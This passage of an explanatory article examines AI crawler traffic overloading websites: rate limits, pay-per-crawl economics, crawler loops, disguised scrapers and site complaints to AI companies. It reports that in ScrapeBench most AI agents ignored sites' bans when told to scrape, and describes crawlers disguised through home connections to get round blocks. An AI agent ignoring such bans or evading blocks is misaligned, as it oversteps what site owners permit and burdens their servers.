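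Crossref made the change because a few users were sending large numbers of complex requests from several IP addresses. It now counts requests by email address as well, so those users can't get a larger allowance by using more machines. They could invent more email addresses because Crossref doesn't check them in advance, but it may block people who repeatedly give false ones. Crossref didn't mention AI in its announcement, and the method doesn't require knowing why a visitor wants the data.

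A wiki could apply the same principle by allowing many requests for current articles and few for comparisons of old revisions. Ordinary readers seldom open those comparisons, so they would hardly notice the limit.

### The price of closing pages

Logins help an operator identify visitors more reliably, but they also turn people away. Weird Gloop estimates that the number of new contributors fell by about 40% after Fandom, another large wiki host, required logins. Weird Gloop competes with Fandom, and other things may have changed at the same time. Still, it is plausible that requiring logins reduced the number, because many people start by correcting one small mistake and some won't create an account to do it.

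Blocks can also stop visitors that a site doesn't object to. The Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages, was blocked from MIT Press's site. If an archive can't save a page, people may not notice the loss until years later, when the original has disappeared.

Open-web advocates' best argument is that a large AI company can sign a contract, register its keys and pay, while a student, a volunteer or a small archive often can't. Lee and Becker acknowledge that a system based on trusted identities may not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable".

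Site owners can answer that somebody has to pay for the servers. As MediaWiki puts it, "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not." An open licence lets anyone reuse an article, but it doesn't require a volunteer project to keep generating the same page for a company that could have downloaded a copy.

AI developers have a reasonable objection to paying for each fetch. They can't tell whether a page is useful until they have read it, and a billion pages would cost $1 million even at the minimum price. Google could easily afford that and gets many of the pages through its search crawler anyway, so the charge would burden new competitors most.

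CDN companies can argue that small sites need an intermediary. The owner of a hobby wiki can't negotiate with every AI company or recognise a crawler from a handful of requests, whereas Cloudflare sees traffic to more than 20% of web domains and can bill AI companies on the sites' behalf. That reach also calls for caution, because Cloudflare decides which bots count as verified, blocks the others by default and runs the payment system. A mistaken classification could shut a harmless program out of a large part of the web at once.

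### Can payment reach undeclared bots?

Payment systems can't directly charge bots that don't identify themselves. Lara Cohen of Cloudflare told AdExchanger that buyers "have to declare their crawler", and a scraper that passes for a person using Chrome isn't asked to pay. Cloudflare can block the scraper if it detects the disguise, but it doesn't need the payment system to do that.

Evading blocks can also be cheaper than paying for access. At the assumed proxy price of $5 per gigabyte, fetching a 50-kilobyte page through a home connection costs $0.00025, a quarter of the minimum pay-per-crawl price. The costs are equal for a 200-kilobyte page. Established companies may still pay to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputation, but these risks matter less to an anonymous data broker.

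Payments from declared bots could still help a site pay for handling the rest of its traffic. At the Semantic Lab, about 150,000 of a million daily requests came from bots that identified themselves. At the minimum price, those requests would bring in $150 a day. Even if each of the other 850,000 requests took 1.5 seconds, processing them would cost about $11 a day. But declared crawlers can refuse to pay and leave. If they all did, the lab would earn nothing and still have 85% of the traffic.

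A more promising approach is to sell access to companies that fetch web pages for AI developers. One of them, Firecrawl, is a new customer of the paid service Wikimedia Enterprise. If such a company gets its copy of Wikipedia from there, all its clients can use that copy, including those that would never have identified themselves to Wikimedia.

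## Why crawlers keep running when they cause harm

Much of the traffic that overloads websites is useless even to whoever sends it. Crawlers have put goods in a shopping cart millions of times and downloaded an unchanged file hundreds of times a day. A person would soon notice and stop, but a crawler usually repeats a fixed instruction with nobody reviewing each run, so it continues until one of its own rules ends the crawl or somebody steps in.

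### A list that never ends

A crawler that follows every link finishes when its queue is empty, which never happens on a site that creates new addresses as fast as the crawler visits them. A 2003 entry on Willison's blog (2025) describes a calendar with a "previous month" link on every page. One crawler followed the link back about 5,500 months, to the year 1542. Two of Willison's own sites, which run on his database-publishing software, Datasette, were similarly affected in October 2025. Visitors can combine Datasette's filters in so many ways that bots kept loading variants of the same page. He added servers to get the sites running again, then switched the filters off.

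Online shops have the same weakness. Suppose a shop lets people filter a product list by six colours, five sizes and whether an item is in stock, sort it in four ways, and page through ten screens of results. If they can also leave the colour, size and order unset, that one list has 4,200 web addresses.

*The AI & bot traffic reality check* (2026), by the web host Kinsta, reports that Meta's crawler, meta-externalagent, repeatedly worked through variations like these on several sites. Some of the loops Kinsta found ran for days before its filters caught them. Search Engine Journal attributes those loops to Meta's crawler, but Kinsta doesn't say which crawlers they involved. A single rule against one kind of loop stopped 550 million requests in 30 days, an average of 212 a second.

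In many online shops, "add to cart" is an ordinary link, and a crawler that follows it makes the server start a shopping session and query the database. Kinsta counted 7.67 million such requests in 24 hours, including 3.75 million under the name ClaudeBot and 710,000 under the name Googlebot. PPC Land (2026) describes the 3.75 million as requests to a single cart page, but Kinsta doesn't say how many shops received them. If they were spread evenly over 1,000 shops, each would get one request every 23 seconds, which most could handle. Kinsta also had a product to promote, since it had launched its own bot protection that month.

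A crawler can get stuck on a site even if it remembers which addresses it has visited. In the forum thread *Getting scraped a lot by ChatGPT*, a website owner reported that GPTBot had fetched 59,233 pages in nine and a half hours. The site was adding a new code to its addresses on every page view, so every link looked new. The owner admitted to being "partly guilty".

A limit on requests per site can fail too. John Levine used a short program and a list of first names to create 6.9 billion linked websites with one page each. 404 Media's *OpenAI Training Bot Crawls 'World's Lamest Content Farm' 3 Million Times* reports that GPTBot was requesting up to 150 pages a second from them in April 2024. Of 3 million requests in one day, 1.8 million were for robots.txt, presumably because GPTBot treated each page as a new site and fetched its rules separately. Because each site had only one page, a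 limit of one request a second per site would hardly have slowed the crawler.

### Why errors and slow replies don't stop a crawler

A reader who gets an error message usually leaves, but a crawler may give up on only that address and continue with thousands more in its queue. After Willison switched off his filters, his logs filled up with bot requests that his server had refused. In a separate post, Kinsta writes that many AI crawlers send requests at a constant high rate whatever the server returns. During his billion-request experiment, Silvers noticed that some bots came back as soon as his site recovered from an outage.

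Some crawlers send fewer requests per second when a server replies slowly, even if nobody designed them to ease the load. A crawler that keeps 100 requests open at a time sends 1,000 a second if each reply takes a tenth of a second, but only ten a second if each takes ten seconds. This may be why the owner of the small code-hosting site saw waves of requests level off once the server slowed down. But the crawler still has 100 requests waiting, so it uses any capacity the server frees up, and readers' requests have to wait alongside the crawler's.

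### Traffic that nobody is watching

A company could find a stuck crawler by looking at its own traffic, but Petrillo and Müller report that large companies don't always know what they are sending to Wikimedia. They also report that several teams in one company may take the same data. If five teams each copy seven million articles a month, Wikimedia serves 35 million pages, though each team may consider its own crawl modest.

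Petrillo and Müller add that new companies often don't understand what their requests cost. This is an informed host's impression, since they name no companies and give no figures. It fits what happened in October 2026, when OpenAI was working with Wikimedia to analyse requests that OpenAI's agents had apparently sent.

The website may be running unattended too. Tumbleson (2026) had hardly touched his statistics site for the game *Halo Infinite* since November 2025. He ignored messages that it was having trouble because it loaded for him. He read the logs only after his own monitoring alerted him, and found 4.6 million requests from GPTBot in the second half of May. They came from about 400 addresses, each making roughly one request every two minutes, so his limit on bursts never took effect.

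### What the operator pays and what the host pays

Even an operator who was watching might see no reason to stop. Suppose a page is worth *v* to the crawler's operator, and fetching it costs the operator *c* and the website's host *h*. The operator fetches the page if *v* > *c*, but the fetch is worthwhile overall only if *v* > *c* + *h*. If *v* falls between *c* and *c* + *h*, the operator gains but the host loses more.

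Suppose fetching a thousand pages costs the operator 1 cent and the host 6 cents. If the pages are worth 5 cents to the operator, the operator gains 4 cents, but the two together lose 2 cents. If the pages are worth 20 cents, the host still loses 6 cents, but the two together gain 13 cents. The challenge in the table is the five-zero Anubis puzzle, which adds about 0.14 cents to the operator's cost per thousand pages if each pass covers three pages.

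| What the site does | Pages worth 5 cents | Pages worth 20 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fetched; overall loss of 2 cents | Fetched; overall gain of 13 cents |
| Sets a challenge the crawler can solve | Fetched; loss of 2.14 cents | Fetched; gain of 12.86 cents |
| Blocks the crawler | Not fetched | Not fetched |
| Charges 6 cents, equal to *h* | Not fetched | Fetched; gain of 13 cents, and the host breaks even |
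| Charges $1, Cloudflare's minimum | Not fetched | Not fetched |

A challenge that the crawler can solve only adds to the waste, unless it raises *c* above *v*. If the crawler can't run it, the challenge works as a block.

Blocking a crawler stops its useful crawling along with the harmful crawling, and the operator may get around the block. At the proxy price assumed earlier, routing requests through home connections would add 25 cents per thousand pages, so disguising the crawler this way would be profitable only if the pages were worth more than 26 cents per thousand.

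In this example, the best price is *h*, because it makes the operator take the host's cost into account. Cloudflare's minimum price is so far above *h* that it also prevents worthwhile fetches, although a publisher may want payment for the writing as well as the server.

In practice, *h* changes from minute to minute with the server's load. A thousand requests to compare old wiki pages cost about 1.25 cents in computing when processors are idle, but when the server is already full, the same requests can keep readers off the site and take up an administrator's evening.

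Some crawlers also send visitors to the host. According to figures from the search-marketing company Botify, cited by PPC Land, Google sends a retail site one visit for every six pages it crawls, and OpenAI sends one for every 198. If a visit is worth a cent to the site, a thousand crawled pages bring in $1.67 from Google and 5 cents from OpenAI. With *h* at 6 cents, the site profits from Google's crawling and loses slightly on OpenAI's.

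Crawlers stuck in loops don't follow the rule that operators fetch a page when its value to them (*v*) exceeds their cost (*c*). Another copy of an unchanged page is worth nothing, so the operator loses money along with the hosts, though its loss may be too small to notice. On the assumed figures, 3.75 million pointless cart requests a day cost the operator $37.50 and the hosts $225.

Crawler operators also leave bulk copies unused partly because using them would often save little money. In a discussion of Ryabitsev's article, one reader argued that a special method for sites that offer their data for cloning would make sense if those sites made up a tenth of a crawl, but not for somebody crawling everything. An operator who cloned the main Linux repository instead of fetching 1.48 million commit pages would save about $15, the cost of nine minutes of a programmer's time at $100 an hour.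 Across all 922 forks, the saving would be over $13,000, so this explanation is weaker for an operator who really crawls them all.

### What happened when sites complained

In the best-documented cases, the site noticed the problem first, and stopping the crawler then depended largely on reaching the right person. Levine's pages had once trapped Bing's crawler, which stopped shortly after someone he knew at Microsoft reported the problem there. In February 2024, he asked a mailing list for network operators for help with two more crawlers. In *Anyone have contacts at the Amazon or OpenAI web spiders?*, Levine (2024) counted 6 million visits from Amazon's crawler and 2.6 million from OpenAI's GPTBot in about a week. Amazon hadn't answered his email, and OpenAI's page about its crawler gave no contact address.

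In his April post to the same list, John Levine wrote that Amazon's crawler had stopped after he found someone to pass on a message, and he asked again for a contact at OpenAI. GPTBot stopped that Thursday afternoon, about two months after his first appeal. OpenAI didn't comment, so it is unclear whether his post was the reason. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *GPTBot makes over 10000 request to my website* does give an email address for such complaints.

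In 2024, Read the Docs tried to contact two companies about heavy crawler traffic, and only one replied. A bug had made that company's crawler download the same files repeatedly, for a total of 73 terabytes, and an outdated redirect at Read the Docs had sent those requests past the CDN's cache. The company answered the email and later paid the bandwidth bill. In June, somebody used a Facebook tool to download another 10 terabytes. An email to the contact address in the tool's user-agent string bounced, and Facebook never replied. Read the Docs couldn't tell whether Meta or an outsider had been using the tool.

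iFixit got a much faster result from Anthropic. In July 2024, ClaudeBot's requests set off the company's alarms, and its chief executive, Kyle Wiens, complained publicly on Wednesday the 24th. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic AI Scraper Hits iFixit’s Website a Million Times in a Day*, Anthropic responded to questions with a page telling owners to block the crawler in robots.txt. iFixit changed its file, and by the next day Wiens could confirm that the crawling had stopped, as Weatherbed, in *Anthropic’s crawler is ignoring websites’ anti-AI scraping policies*, reported for The Verge.

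Accounts differ on whether iFixit added a ban or a crawl-delay. A delay alone should have slowed ClaudeBot rather than stopped it. Either way, ClaudeBot responded within about a day, which was quick given how seldom many bots re-read robots.txt. But Anthropic's answer left all other sites to discover the problem themselves.

The jobs site Freelancer.com received 3.5 million visits from an Anthropic-linked crawler in four hours, or 243 a second, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Nieman Lab (2024). By 30 July, the company had told 404 Media that ClaudeBot would now obey bans that named two retired Anthropic crawlers, according to *Websites are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (2024). This change also helped sites that hadn't complained, hundreds of which still had such bans.

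Later cases include fewer such exchanges, partly because a site can't tell whom to contact when a crawler is disguised. In 2026, Kinsta used filters to end the loops on its shops. Wikimedia made its announcement about OpenAI's agents five months after the outage.

### Carelessness and intent

The loops look like carelessness, because the crawlers' operators were paying to collect pages they couldn't use, and the crawlers that Kinsta lists gave recognisable names. Search Engine Journal also blames poor coding or too few safeguards, not malice.

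Disguise is harder to explain as carelessness. On the figures above, sending requests through home connections raises the crawler operator's cost from 1 cent to 26 cents per thousand pages. Anyone who pays that much presumably expects sites to refuse and wants the pages anyway, although customers of a ready-made scraping service may get the disguise without asking for it. One site operator told Ryabitsev-Prime that known bots "came back in disguise" after rate limiting. The site operator may have been wrong that these were the same bots, but Cloudflare saw a similar sequence when it blocked Perplexity. Petrillo and Müller also report that some crawlers get around Wikimedia's limits.

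An operator can know that a site doesn't want its crawler without knowing that the server is failing. A proxy customer sees the pages that arrive but not the load on the site's processors. Disguised crawlers can also be wasteful. Ryabitsev-Prime pointed out that the bots that posed as b4 on the kernel's mail archive could have cloned the archive instead. He blames the waste on companies determined to "win the AI race at all costs".

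Crawler operators have little reason to want these sites offline, since they can't collect pages from a server that is down. The evidence fits deliberate evasion better than deliberate damage, and the overload seems to be a side effect that operators don't check for. Failing to check is harder to excuse once a site has told them about the overload.

### Agents that can read an error message

An ordinary crawler cannot recognise when its task has become absurd. An AI agent that reads each page could notice that a calendar has reached the year 1542, or that a site offers all its data as a download. A reader of Ryabitsev-Prime's thread suggested announcing the kernel's bulk downloads on the Anubis page, because agents or the people running them might then choose that easier method.

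So far, there is more reason to think that agents could recognize harm and stop than that they will. In ScrapeBench, most agents nearly always ignored a site's ban when told to scrape, though they might respond differently to signs that a server was failing. Each agent also sees only its own requests, so if a thousand agents open 20 pages each, none can tell from a slow page that it is contributing to the slowdown.

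An agent that calls a language model for every page also costs its operator more. At an assumed tenth of a cent per call, a thousand pages cost $1 instead of 1 cent, and a loop soon shows up on the bill. If the agent instead writes a small program to fetch the pages, that cost no longer limits it, because the program runs without calling the model or using its judgment. In Kinsta's report, David Belson, formerly of Cloudflare, describes a similar problem with a beginner who "vibe coded a bot today and let it loose" (had an AI write the code) without checking robots.txt.

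### Safeguards on the crawler's side

Checking whether a file has changed before downloading it again has the clearest benefit. Read the Docs gives the example of a 5.9-megabyte file that hadn't changed since 2021. Crawlers downloaded files like it hundreds of times each. At 300 downloads a day, this file would use 1.8 gigabytes of bandwidth daily, but a crawler that used its ETag would download it only once. Crawler operators would benefit too, because cached requests generally don't count against Read the Docs' rate limits.

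A request budget, which caps the pages a crawler may fetch from a site in a day, would eventually end any loop. Counting requests by site name alone would not have worked on Levine's pages, but they all shared one IP address and one security certificate, so a budget for each address would have caught them. Levine said Googlebot visited about once a day, which suggests that Google has some such limit, but Googlebot still made 710,000 cart requests at Kinsta.

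A crawler could also stop when new pages closely resemble those it already has. That would work on Levine's nearly identical pages and on many product filter pages. It would help much less on git.kernel.org, where every commit is different.

The evidence for backing off on errors is mostly arithmetic. In the earlier example of a burst at a wiki, 8,000 requests were waiting after ten seconds. If the crawler had halved its rate each second until it reached 125 requests a second, the queue would have peaked at 1,150. The program that directs the whole crawl has to slow it down, because in a swarm each address makes only a few requests.

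The evidence that having a reachable owner matters is fairly consistent, though it comes from complaints such as those by Levine and Read the Docs rather than controlled tests. Site owners can at least identify declared bots from public lists such as *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (Petrosyan, 2026), which includes official IP ranges.

Contacting operators has also worked for automated jobs unrelated to AI. When Ryabitsev-Prime asked people who run automated testing systems to stop having dozens of machines clone the kernel at once, a developer replied that his project already used a local mirror. The mirror checked the main repository every five minutes and another repository every six hours, and he offered to change either interval.
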